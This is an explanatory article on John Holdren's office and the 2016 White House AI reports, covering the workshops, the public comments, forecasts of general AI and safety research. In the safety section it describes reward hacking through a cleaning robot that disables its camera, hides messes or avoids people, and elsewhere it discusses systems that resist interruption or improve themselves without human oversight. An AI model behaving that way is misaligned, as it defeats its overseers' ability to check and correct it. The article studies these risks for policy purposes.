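# John Holdren and the Obama White House's 2016 reports on the future of artificial intelligence

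## Who was John Holdren, and how did his office come to study AI in 2016?

John P. Holdren is an American physicist who was President Barack Obama's science adviser from March 2009 to January 2017. In that post he directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. In 2016 OSTP held public workshops on artificial intelligence (AI), asked the public for written comments, and helped write three reports. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) (the October report) surveyed the technology and the policy questions it raised. It came out on 12 October with the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (the R&D plan), which covered federally funded research. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*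 (2016) (the December report) followed on 20 December and covered jobs.

People sometimes cite the October report as Holdren's. He chaired the council that issued it and signed its cover letter, but other officials did most of the work, and computing was not his field.

### Holdren's career

Holdren trained in aeronautics, astronautics and plasma physics. He earned two degrees at MIT and, in 1970, a doctorate at Stanford on the stability of plasmas, the ionised gases that fusion researchers try to confine. He taught for more than two decades at the University of California, Berkeley, and for thirteen years at Harvard, where he held a chair in environmental policy. His research covered energy technology, climate and other environmental change, and ways to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons.

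From 1987 to 1997, Holdren chaired the executive committee of the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists together to discuss weapons and world security, and he gave the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize lecture in 1995. He chaired the National Academy of Sciences' committee on international security and arms control from 1993 to 2003, and served on Bill Clinton's council of science advisers from 1994 to 2001. The Senate confirmed him unanimously as OSTP director in March 2009. By the summer of 2016 he was the longest-serving science adviser in the country's history, according to Scientific American's *Obama's Top Scientist Talks Shrinking Budgets, Donald Trump and His Biggest Regret*, a reprint of an interview with *Nature*.

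Physics Today's *Holdren lauds Obama's science and technology accomplishments* (2016) describes the office that spring. Holdren held the rank of assistant to the president, one level above his predecessor John Marburger, and that rank is supposed to bring direct access to the Oval Office. OSTP had a record 135 staff, but three of its four associate director posts were vacant, including the one for technology. The technology vacancy may partly explain why AI went to another part of OSTP, the staff of the US Chief Technology Officer, Megan Smith.

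### OSTP, NSTC and PCAST

Holdren led or helped to lead three bodies that are easy to confuse. One of them, OSTP, is a White House office that Congress created in 1976. It has its own staff and works on policy and the science budget.

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) coordinates science policy across the federal agencies. OSTP's director manages it, and the October report lists Holdren as the council's chair. The council works through five committees, each with subcommittees and working groups. Both October documents came from the NSTC.

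Holdren co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts, but it did not write the 2016 AI reports. Its closest contribution was a 2014 study of big data and privacy, which the October report cites as an earlier statement of the same worries about fairness and accountability when software makes decisions about people. Unlike a PCAST report, which gives the judgement of outside scientists, an NSTC report is a text that the agencies have agreed on among themselves.

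### The announcement of 3 May

Ed Felten, a Deputy US Chief Technology Officer at OSTP, announced the AI initiative in a blog post on 3 May 2016, which Robohub reprinted as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). He explained the timing by saying that a run of research breakthroughs had followed years of slow progress and had attracted investment. The October report later illustrated this with results from a popular test in which software must identify what a photograph shows. The best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

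Felten was mostly hopeful in his post, giving examples from medicine, teaching and self-driving cars. He also warned that AI systems "can behave in surprising ways" and that people were coming to rely on them to give advice and run machinery.

The post announced four public workshops, which would feed into a public report later in the year, and a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which was due to meet for the first time the following week. The subcommittee would watch for technical milestones in government, in industry and abroad, and help coordinate federal activity. Until the administration ended, it would also push agencies to use AI in delivering public services, for instance through pilot projects.

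### The workshops

Inside Privacy's *White House announces artificial intelligence workshops and working group* lists the four events OSTP first planned: law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, social good in Washington on 7 June, safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and near-term social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. An event in Palo Alto on 23 June was added later.

The University of Washington co-hosted the opening workshop in Seattle, where the main question was whether government should regulate AI. None of the speakers quoted in MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016) wanted a broad AI law. Felten said the government was "nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI". Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the organisers, preferred using powers the government already had, such as its purchasing power and coordination among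 agencies. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought it was far too early to regulate AI. He believed deep learning was still almost entirely human work, so the people who built a system were responsible for what it did.

The speakers were more worried about how institutions were already using software. One panel discussed a program for predicting future offenders that appeared to be racially biased. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued that the problem was people using such tools to oppress others in finance, criminal justice and education. Several academics supported treating those who collect large amounts of data and use AI as "information fiduciaries", with legal duties of good faith and trustworthiness. A developer might then be held responsible for training a system on poor data. Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina wanted each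 maker of driverless cars to argue publicly that its vehicles were safe and then monitor them for as long as they were in use.

Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research said that agencies relying on AI would need staff who understood its limits, and that students should learn ethics alongside programming. Both ideas closely resemble recommendations in the October report.

The second workshop, in Washington, was about uses of AI. Wright (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, reported for the Computing Community Consortium, a co-host, that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave one keynote and Lynn Overmann of OSTP gave another, on AI in criminal justice. Hager, Drobnis and colleagues (2017) published the fullest account the following March, also titled *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*. They described the day's four themes: cities, sustainability, health and public welfare.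 They accepted that ethical and safety concerns deserved attention but did not want them to crowd out benefits that were already arriving.

One of their examples is Surtrac, a system in Pittsburgh that senses approaching traffic and adjusts the signals in response, while most traffic signals follow a fixed timetable. In its first deployment, travel times fell by 25 percent, waiting times by more than 40 percent and emissions by 21 percent. Another example, PAWS, uses data on past poaching to predict where poachers are likely to strike next, then uses game theory to plan ranger patrols that are hard to predict. The University of Chicago built a model that scores police officers on their risk of an adverse incident with the public. Compared with the existing warning system, it identified 10 to 20 percent more of the officers who went on to have such an incident, with 50 to 60 percent fewer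 false alarms.

These figures come from the developers themselves, several of whom were Hager's co-authors. The October report still drew heavily on the workshop. Its chapter on AI for the public good cites talks on traffic signals and care for combat wounds, and describes others on anti-poaching patrols and using tourists' photographs to track whales.

**Palo Alto.** The Stanford event was part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, a US government gathering, and was broader than the others. More than 300 people heard fifteen speakers over four hours, according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence's social benefits* (2016). Megan Smith described government uses of AI, from planning space missions to forecasting job growth, and asked how to bring everyone into the discussion. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-chaired the event, said the outcome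 would depend on who went into the field, and in part on whether more women did. Members of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence previewed their first report, on everyday uses of AI in cities by 2030. The October report cites that study for its history of the field.

The last workshop, AI Now, was held in New York and was the most critical in tone. Kate Crawford chaired it with Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group, and the two companies' research arms supported it. According to the AI Now Institute, about a hundred experts met in a closed session during the day, and a free public event followed in the evening. The themes were inequality, labour, health and ethics over the next five to ten years. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) reports that Crawford's underlying questions were who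 would benefit from these systems, who would decide how they worked, and who would bear the risks.

The sharpest example that GeekWire recorded came from Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, who had studied a Google advertising service that offered to look up arrest records when someone searched for a name that sounded black, including her own first name. She said that she raised this with Google and that the company chose not to change it. She wanted elected officials to set the norms and algorithms to be open to testing and inspection, much as consumer groups test physical products. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described his company's project to detect eye disease from a million scans at a London hospital, and the independent panel that reviewed the company's work in Britain. Sweeney replied drily that in the United States he could simply have taken the data. Lucy Suchman of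 Lancaster University doubted that a robot could provide care at all and suggested paying human carers better.

Accounts differ on whether there were four workshops or five. The AI Now Institute counts four, and GeekWire's list of the earlier events leaves out Palo Alto. The October report counts five, as do Hager and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that OSTP added the Stanford evening, already part of the summit's programme, as a fifth event after announcing the other four.

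According to the October report, more than 2,000 people in total attended the five events in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. The co-hosts also arranged separate meetings or conference sessions alongside each event, and government staff attended these too, so officials heard more than the public record of the workshops contains.

### The public consultation

OSTP also issued a Request for Information (RFI), a formal call for public comment. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 27 June, and comments closed on 22 July. Anyone could reply by web form, fax or post, in no more than 2,000 words.

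The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics. Four were also the subjects of the planned workshops: law and governance, public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Six more concerned developing the field: the most pressing research questions, gaps in research, scientific training, ways to encourage work across disciplines, data sets that would speed development, and the use of prizes or advance purchase commitments to encourage socially useful products. The last was for any other comments. Respondents could address safety and control without answering the other topics.

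OSTP received 161 responses, which Felten and Lyons (2016) published on 6 September and described as coming from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. The respondents were few and self-selected, so their replies are a useful record of what interested parties thought in mid-2016 but weak evidence of public opinion. This matters because the October report relies on a "general consensus" of the commenters when it argues against broad regulation.

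### Who wrote the reports

The new subcommittee developed the October report, and the NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed it and concurred. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to Smith, was the subcommittee's executive secretary. She was also the contact for the RFI and later co-wrote the Washington workshop's report. Afua Bruce was the NSTC's executive director. Twenty departments and agencies, from the Department of Labor to the Central Intelligence Agency, had seats on the subcommittee, as did seven White House offices.

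Some bibliographies credit *Preparing for the future of Artificial intelligence* to just two people. One at Syracuse University lists it under Holdren and Bruce (2016), apparently because their names come first on the NSTC's staff page. The report lists no authors and includes thanks to staff from across the government.

The December report came from a different group of offices, with a stronger focus on economics. Three economic offices (the National Economic Council, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Office of Management and Budget), along with OSTP and the Domestic Policy Council, contributed to *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), the White House post that introduced the report.

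### What Holdren himself said

Holdren signed one statement about AI, the October report's cover letter, together with Smith. In it, they called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people in broadly applicable intelligence within twenty years, though they expected machines to overtake people on more and more particular tasks in the meantime. They were also hopeful about what AI could do for the economy and for society, provided that officials, companies and civic groups cooperated to limit its dangers and spread its gains.

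A cover letter of this kind shows that Holdren accepted the report's position, but not that he had worked it out himself. He had backed a forecast with a deadline before, though. In 1980 he helped the biologist Paul Ehrlich set up a bet with the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in 1990. The prices fell, and Ehrlich and Holdren lost.

His public appearances that year were mostly about other subjects. In April he gave a long speech on the administration's record in science. The account in Physics Today covers teaching, climate, clean energy, research budgets and asteroids, but does not mention AI. AI did not come up in his *Nature* interview either, published the day before the New York workshop. Asked there about gene editing, Holdren replied that a technology so widely available and fairly easy to use posed a very different problem of control from nuclear weapons. This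 does not prove that he lacked interest in AI, since interviewers choose their questions and he kept his advice to Obama private. In the same interview, which Scientific American reprinted, he said, "I don't talk about what I told the president."

The October report clearly agrees with Holdren's own views on one subject, basic research. In the April speech, he said that the country spent too little on research and that he was astonished basic research had become controversial in parts of Congress. The report recommends that the government prioritize basic and long-term AI research because private companies are unlikely to pay for it.

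### What the October report contains

The October report begins with a short history of AI and an explanation of machine learning. It then covers public uses, regulation, research and the workforce, fairness and safety, and international and military questions. Its 23 recommendations fall into the following groups.

| Subject | Numbers | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Public good and government use | 1–4 | Partnerships with AI researchers, open data, more capable agencies, shared standards |
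| Regulation and transport | 5–9 | Technical experts in rule-making, shared safety data, new air traffic control, evolving rules for automated vehicles and drones |
| Watching progress | 10–12 | Regular reports on milestones at home and abroad, with information from industry |
| Research and workforce | 13–14 | Priority for basic research, a study of the supply of AI workers |
| Jobs | 15 | A follow-on report by the end of 2016 |
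| Fairness, ethics and safety | 16–19 | Evidence that systems making decisions about people work fairly, ethics teaching, a field of AI safety engineering |
| International relations | 20–21 | A government-wide strategy, closer exchange with other countries |
| Cybersecurity and weapons | 22–23 | Joint planning by AI and security staff, a single policy on autonomous weapons |

Most of these recommendations are for an agency to explore, consider or continue something. Only the fifteenth has a deadline, which the administration met eleven days early. Several others are for the subcommittee that wrote the report to do further work, including tracking milestones. The administration had a hundred days left in office when the report was published.

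Much of the report relies on a distinction between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI handles a specific application area, such as translation, image recognition, driving or strategy games. According to the report, each of these problems seems to need its own methods, which is why nobody had managed to extend a narrow solution into a general one. General AI is a "notional future" system whose behaviour appears at least as intelligent as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks".

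These definitions leave out systems that fall between them. A single system that could translate, write software and answer medical questions, but could not yet do everything a person can, would be too broad for the report's Narrow AI and not capable enough for its General AI. This omission mattered little in 2016, because each system in use did only one kind of thing.

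## What did the October report say about general AI and long-term risk?

The October report discusses General AI in about a page of its introduction. It covers how far off General AI is and what people fear from it, and concludes that the government should do very little about those fears.

### The passage on General AI

The NSTC's Committee on Technology saw a "broad chasm" between the Narrow AI of 2016 and General AI, and decades of research had done little to narrow it. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. In a footnote, it recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years. It took forty. Early forecasts about machine translation had been just as hopeful. In the same footnote, the committee warned readers against assuming that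 a machine that does one task well could do many others.

The committee then described the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, which might design a better one still, until machines had quickly become far more intelligent than people. In the worst version, people lose control of their future or die out. The committee thought it "far from certain" that such growth was likely, or even possible. Machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing ours. (Machines would still end up more intelligent than people, so this possibility is mainly a reason to expect more warning.) The committee added that many researchers had a more positive view, in which AI systems would be helpers and teammates.

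The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy". The government should work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It was prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but it should not be the main driver of policy.

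### Why the committee thought the fears could wait

The committee did not call the fears groundless. It said that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. Its reasoning seems to be this:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The best way to prepare for its risks is to deal with the problems of present systems and pay for some research on later ones.
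3. The government should do those things anyway.
4. So near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears are justified.
5. So the fears should have little effect on near-term policy.

The last step would be sound if the policies were exactly the same. If one policy is best however the facts turn out, officials can adopt it without first settling how likely each outcome is.

The word "almost" makes this less secure. Suppose one extra measure brings a net loss of *c* if the fears are unfounded and a net benefit of *L* if they are sound, and the probability that they are sound is *p*. The measure is worth taking when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If *p* is 1 percent, the benefit must be more than 99 times the loss. So even when two policies are nearly identical, the small difference between them can matter more than everything they share.

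The committee also assumed, without saying so, that the government would have time to change course once General AI seemed near. Its shared list already included a response to the fears, research on managing General AI. Few people would fund that research if they were sure that General AI was harmless or would never arrive.

### What respondents told the White House

Both believers and sceptics replied to the public consultation, so it offers a good check on this argument as it stood in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep highly capable AI safe, collected excerpts about long-term risk in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI chose and shortened the excerpts, so they are a better guide to the range of opinion than to how many people held each view.

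Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, offered four "shovel ready" research topics:

- keeping a system's behaviour as intended when people can seldom check it
- removing any incentive for a system to resist interruption
- preventing destructive shortcuts that satisfy an objective too literally
- working out what people want when people are not perfectly rational

Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on value alignment so that the field could start work before serious problems occurred.

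Nate Soares of MIRI said researchers were worried that a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite the ones its designers had meant. He was trying to correct the misunderstanding that they feared machines would become conscious and rebel, as in films.

Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce raised the objection that Soares had tried to preempt. Day wrote that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could acquire a will and consciousness of their own, and that the real danger lay in human error and malice. This does not answer Soares, whose argument requires only a capable system with a badly specified goal. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made the better point that nobody could quantify the risk, so officials should not talk as if it were known. He thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school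 debate clubs".

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, offered a partial reply from the mathematician I. J. Good, who once guessed that an "ultraintelligent" machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine could do harm on that scale instead. A risk nobody can measure may still be worth studying when so much could depend on it.

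Despite this disagreement, the two sides asked for similar things. Stephen Smith, replying for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. But he called for urgent research on safer AI and for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as high-speed financial trading, so that people could still oversee them. Soares, who took superintelligence seriously, advised against broad regulation and asked for technical research and incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing.

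This is the strongest evidence in the committee's favour. If the people most worried about General AI did not want a different policy in 2016, it is hard to blame officials for not adopting one. The evidence deserves somewhat less weight because most of OSTP's questions were about developing the field, and several of those who recommended safety research did such research for a living. But MIRI also called the finished report "very promising" and its recommendations on General AI reasonable.

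Bill Hibbard, who expected General AI and had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was less content with the report. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he objected to its remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were closer comparisons. He suspected that officials knew this and were trying not to alarm the public, though he offered no evidence. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI around the world, as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a policy that would be hard to justify if AI were only as important as mobile computing.

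### Milestones and monitoring

Waiting is reasonable only if there will be some warning, and President Obama was more open about this than the committee. In an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quotes, he said that General AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He saw "some prudence" in having benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. He thought that if it took three or five decades, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

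Officials had asked researchers at the workshops and related meetings what such benchmarks might be. Some expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until one system could handle a wide range of loosely structured tasks. The October report gives the example of a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Other researchers looked for a single technique to replace several specialised ones. Others thought General AI depended on solving particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to new ones. A model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then learn much faster how to translate Chinese into French, or write poetry in Russian.

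The last two of these were good choices. Large language models, which developers train on enormous collections of text, can now translate, answer questions and program, which used to take many separate systems. The same model can translate Chinese into French and write a Russian poem. The housecleaning robot was a poorer guide, because software could handle a wide range of tasks before robots could.

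This part of the report led to three recommendations. Recommendation 10 was that the NSTC's AI subcommittee should monitor developments, keep its list of milestones up to date, report regularly to senior officials and consider reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 was to watch the state of AI in other countries. Recommendation 12 was that companies should keep the government informed about their general progress, including whether they were likely to reach a milestone soon. The report also suggested repeated surveys of experts, prediction markets and analysis of trends in patents and publications.

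One weakness of this scheme was that none of the recommendations included an action to take when a milestone was reached. An official who learned that one method had begun to replace several others could have reported it, but would have had no plan to follow.

The other weakness was access, which the committee itself recognized. In 2016 academics did most basic AI research, along with commercial labs that regularly published their findings. The committee warned that if competition made the labs more secretive, monitoring would become harder and public concern might grow. Yet Recommendation 12 let companies decide what to tell the government. A 2023 executive order later made some reporting compulsory. The committee's concern about secrecy was fair. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because, as Scientific American reported, the company considered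 it too good at finding software vulnerabilities. When companies keep their strongest models private, outsiders cannot follow progress by reading papers and trying products.

### Amodei's 2026 proposals as a test

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for a US law on the most capable AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

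Some of these measures fit the committee's argument well. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, which would turn Recommendation 12 from a request into a requirement. All of these measures would be useful even if AI threatened nothing worse than computer crime or help with biological weapons.

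The same is true of two conditions that Amodei attaches to any federal law: states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter rules, and companies that comply with the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports both conditions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's commercial release, and also its training or internal use by the company developing it, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Blocking a release makes sense to anyone who worries about misuse. The reason to block training or internal use is more likely to be that the model could be stolen or could do harm without any outside user. The second risk is close to what the committee had set aside as a long-term concern.

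The case for the speed limit rests almost entirely on that concern. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that one builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. The 2016 report called this an intelligence explosion. If the danger is real, the wait gives people time to examine each model before it shapes the next, but if not, the rule mostly delays useful products.

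The committee may still have been right about 2016. No AI system could then do much of the work of building another, so a waiting period would have had nothing to apply to, and a detailed AI law might well have regulated the wrong things. Amodei did not ask for binding rules early either. In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws. Amodei waited until June 2026, with the risks "clearly here", to call for regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety.

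The argument fails for measures that take years to prepare. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that AI advances at "lightning pace" while policy, "especially legislation", moves very slowly. International agreements may take longer still. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among well-funded labs in several countries. A government that waits until the fears affect policy has to start hiring testers, drafting laws and negotiating when it already needs the results. The committee could have recommended some of that preparation without knowing what General AI would look like. It did so for research and monitoring, but not for legal powers.

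Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is too short. He makes the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model. Even then, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty.

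Anthropic has already voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Lifland estimates that keeping to 14 days throughout would delay the same two events by about two weeks and four weeks. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

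### "Very unlikely" within twenty years

The October report's statements about when General AI might arrive do not fit together well. The cover letter describes it as "very unlikely" within twenty years, or by October 2036. The committee wrote that it was "at least decades" away, but the footnote to that sentence gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, well within the twenty years, to centuries away. Later the report cites a survey in which half the respondents thought General AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, four years after the twenty-year period ends.

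For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought it 10, 50 and 90 percent likely, assuming that science continued without serious disruption.

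| Group | Replies | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents (median) | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Most-cited AI authors (median) | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

So the typical respondent saw a one in ten chance by 2022, six years after the report came out. If the probability rises in a straight line between the dates in the table, it reaches about 41 percent by 2036 for all respondents and about 28 percent for the most-cited authors, both higher than what most people mean by "very unlikely".

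There are good reasons to give the survey less weight. Its definition is less demanding than the report's definition of General AI, so General AI could arrive later than the survey's dates without contradicting them. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, and those from the general AI conferences were already committed to the idea. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to gauge opinion, not make well-founded predictions.

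Still, the committee cited no better poll for the consensus it relied on. The poll's respondents also gave, on average, a 31 percent chance that such machines would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The committee's summary leaves out this result, which bears directly on policy.

The history of failed predictions is a better defence of the cover letter. The report cites a review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012, most of which predicted General AI in about twenty years. Anyone who had said "not within twenty years" at any time from 1950 to 1996 would have been right. But the same footnote cites another review, which found that technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That is a reason to be less confident in either direction than "very unlikely" implies.

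Ten years later, the report's claim of a "broad chasm" between Narrow and General AI has held up less well than its forecast of when General AI would arrive. Developers did not need a separate method for each application, and models that fit neither of the report's definitions are now ordinary products. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he dated a sharp acceleration to about that summer. But General AI, as the report defined it, has not arrived. AI research is one of the cognitive tasks that people do, and Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people.

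The forecast that Holdren signed has almost ten years left, and opinions differ widely about what will happen in that time. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be able to build its successor. Lifland takes the prospect seriously enough to want a pause now. Others distrust such talk, especially from companies with something to sell. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, as saying that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. The forecast could still come true, but only if progress slows a good deal or the parts of AI research that people still do prove much harder to automate than Amodei expects.

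## What did the reports say about making AI safe?

Most of the October report's material on safety came from one workshop, which OSTP and Carnegie Mellon University held in Pittsburgh in June 2016. The R&D plan covered safety research in more detail and included a short passage on machines that rewrite their own software.

### The Pittsburgh workshop

The public workshop on 28 June featured 17 technical experts, according to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement by Spice (2016), *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*. A smaller technical session took place the day before. Andrew Moore and Dario Amodei, the two speakers who matter most to the October report, spoke at that earlier session, according to the university's programme, *Recorded Sessions* (2016). Moore was the university's dean of computer science. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic,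 was then a researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups.

Moore argued that AI algorithms were too opaque for anyone to predict their failures by inspecting them, so the best protection was extensive testing. He said developers should list many bad outcomes and write specialised tests to rule out each one. The National Science and Technology Council's committee gave the example of photo-captioning software that had labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned faces "gorilla". The software's developers had tested it, and it was right about a high percentage of photos, but high overall accuracy doesn't rule out a rare error that does a lot of harm. A separate test on human faces, with people checking the captions, might have caught the mislabelling.

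Moore's method finds only the failures that somebody thinks to look for. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, an attendee's account, reports that he also recognised that an AI system can behave in too many ways for anyone to check them all. He discussed random testing and mathematical proof, and said that trying to prove a system safe often uncovers unsafe cases. Sarah Loos of Google warned that such proofs can take a great deal of computing. Tom Dietterich, the president of the AAAI, recommended running several models in parallel and searching creatively for flaws. These methods expose many problems but cannot show that none are left.

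Many speakers worried about how an accident would affect the field. Moore thought that AI could soon save many lives, but that one accident might frighten the public and freeze research. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI with genetically modified crops in Europe, where he thought a few health incidents had made people overlook large benefits. The attendee took long-term dangers seriously but said that hardly anyone else did. The attendee also admitted to having written down little of the more routine discussion.

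Amodei told the audience that public debate was too focused on superhuman AI. He saw the long-term dangers as "extreme versions of accident risk" and thought it was too early to work on them directly. He said anyone who wanted to reduce them should start with the safety of present systems. The committee made nearly the same argument that October when it set superintelligence aside.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

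Amodei's talk mostly summarized *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that he, Chris Olah and four colleagues had released that month. The October report quotes the paper's list of five problems in full. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harm, and its running example is a cleaning robot.

Two of the problems come from giving the robot the wrong goal. If its designers reward it only for cleaning fast, it may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. The designers cannot list everything the robot should leave alone, so they need a general way to make it careful.

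The other is reward hacking, in which the robot earns its reward without doing the job. Suppose the robot loses a point for each mess it can see. It can get the highest possible score, zero, by cleaning everything, but also by switching off its camera, which is much less work. It might also cover the messes, or hide from people who could point out new ones.

Scalable oversight is the problem of goals that take too much effort to check often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. Asking is the surest way to find out whether somebody wants an object, but nobody will answer a hundred questions a day, so the robot has to learn what to do from a few answers.

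The last two problems are about learning. A robot that learns by experiment should try different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits that worked on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

The committee summed up these problems as the question of how to give machines common sense, and said that progress was slow. That description fits the mop example better than the camera example, because a robot could understand exactly what its owners want and still switch off its camera if training had taught it to pursue the reward.

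### The standard for deployment

The October report says that an AI system "cannot and should not be deployed" unless practitioners can achieve "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable, with no unacceptable risk of serious harm. The "cannot" probably reflects what experts had said at the workshops, that safety concerns were one of the main things holding AI back. As a prediction, it has not held up well, because people have been quick to adopt systems they know make mistakes.

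Tests alone can seldom justify much confidence about rare disasters. A system that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. So a developer who wants to be 95 percent confident that a fault occurs less than once in a million uses needs about three million tests without a failure. The tests also have to resemble real use. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) gave the example of a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night, and there are many such situations.

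Speakers in Pittsburgh wanted AI developers to learn from engineers in older fields, who build aircraft, power plants, bridges and vehicles and do not rely on testing alone. The lessons included how to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They also included verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets both its formal specification and its users' real needs.

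The committee thought that engineering fields usually begin as a craft, move on to commercial production guided by rules of thumb, and mature with established theory and trained professionals. It said that AI in 2016 was often "as much art as science". This limits how much AI developers can learn from older engineering fields. An aircraft engineer can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but AI developers had no comparable theory of when a trained model would fail.

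Recommendation 19 was that AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies should work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". The AAAI had asked for much the same in its reply to OSTP. The recommendation assigned no tasks to federal agencies.

Neither Recommendation 19 nor the deployment standard was a legal duty. A company that released a system without justified confidence broke no law unless existing rules, such as those on vehicle safety, covered the product. The committee also let practitioners decide when their own confidence was justified. Recommendation 16 came closest to an obligation, but it too only advised federal agencies to take extra care, using evidence from verification and validation, when AI helps them make important decisions about individuals.

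### Strategy 4 of the R&D plan

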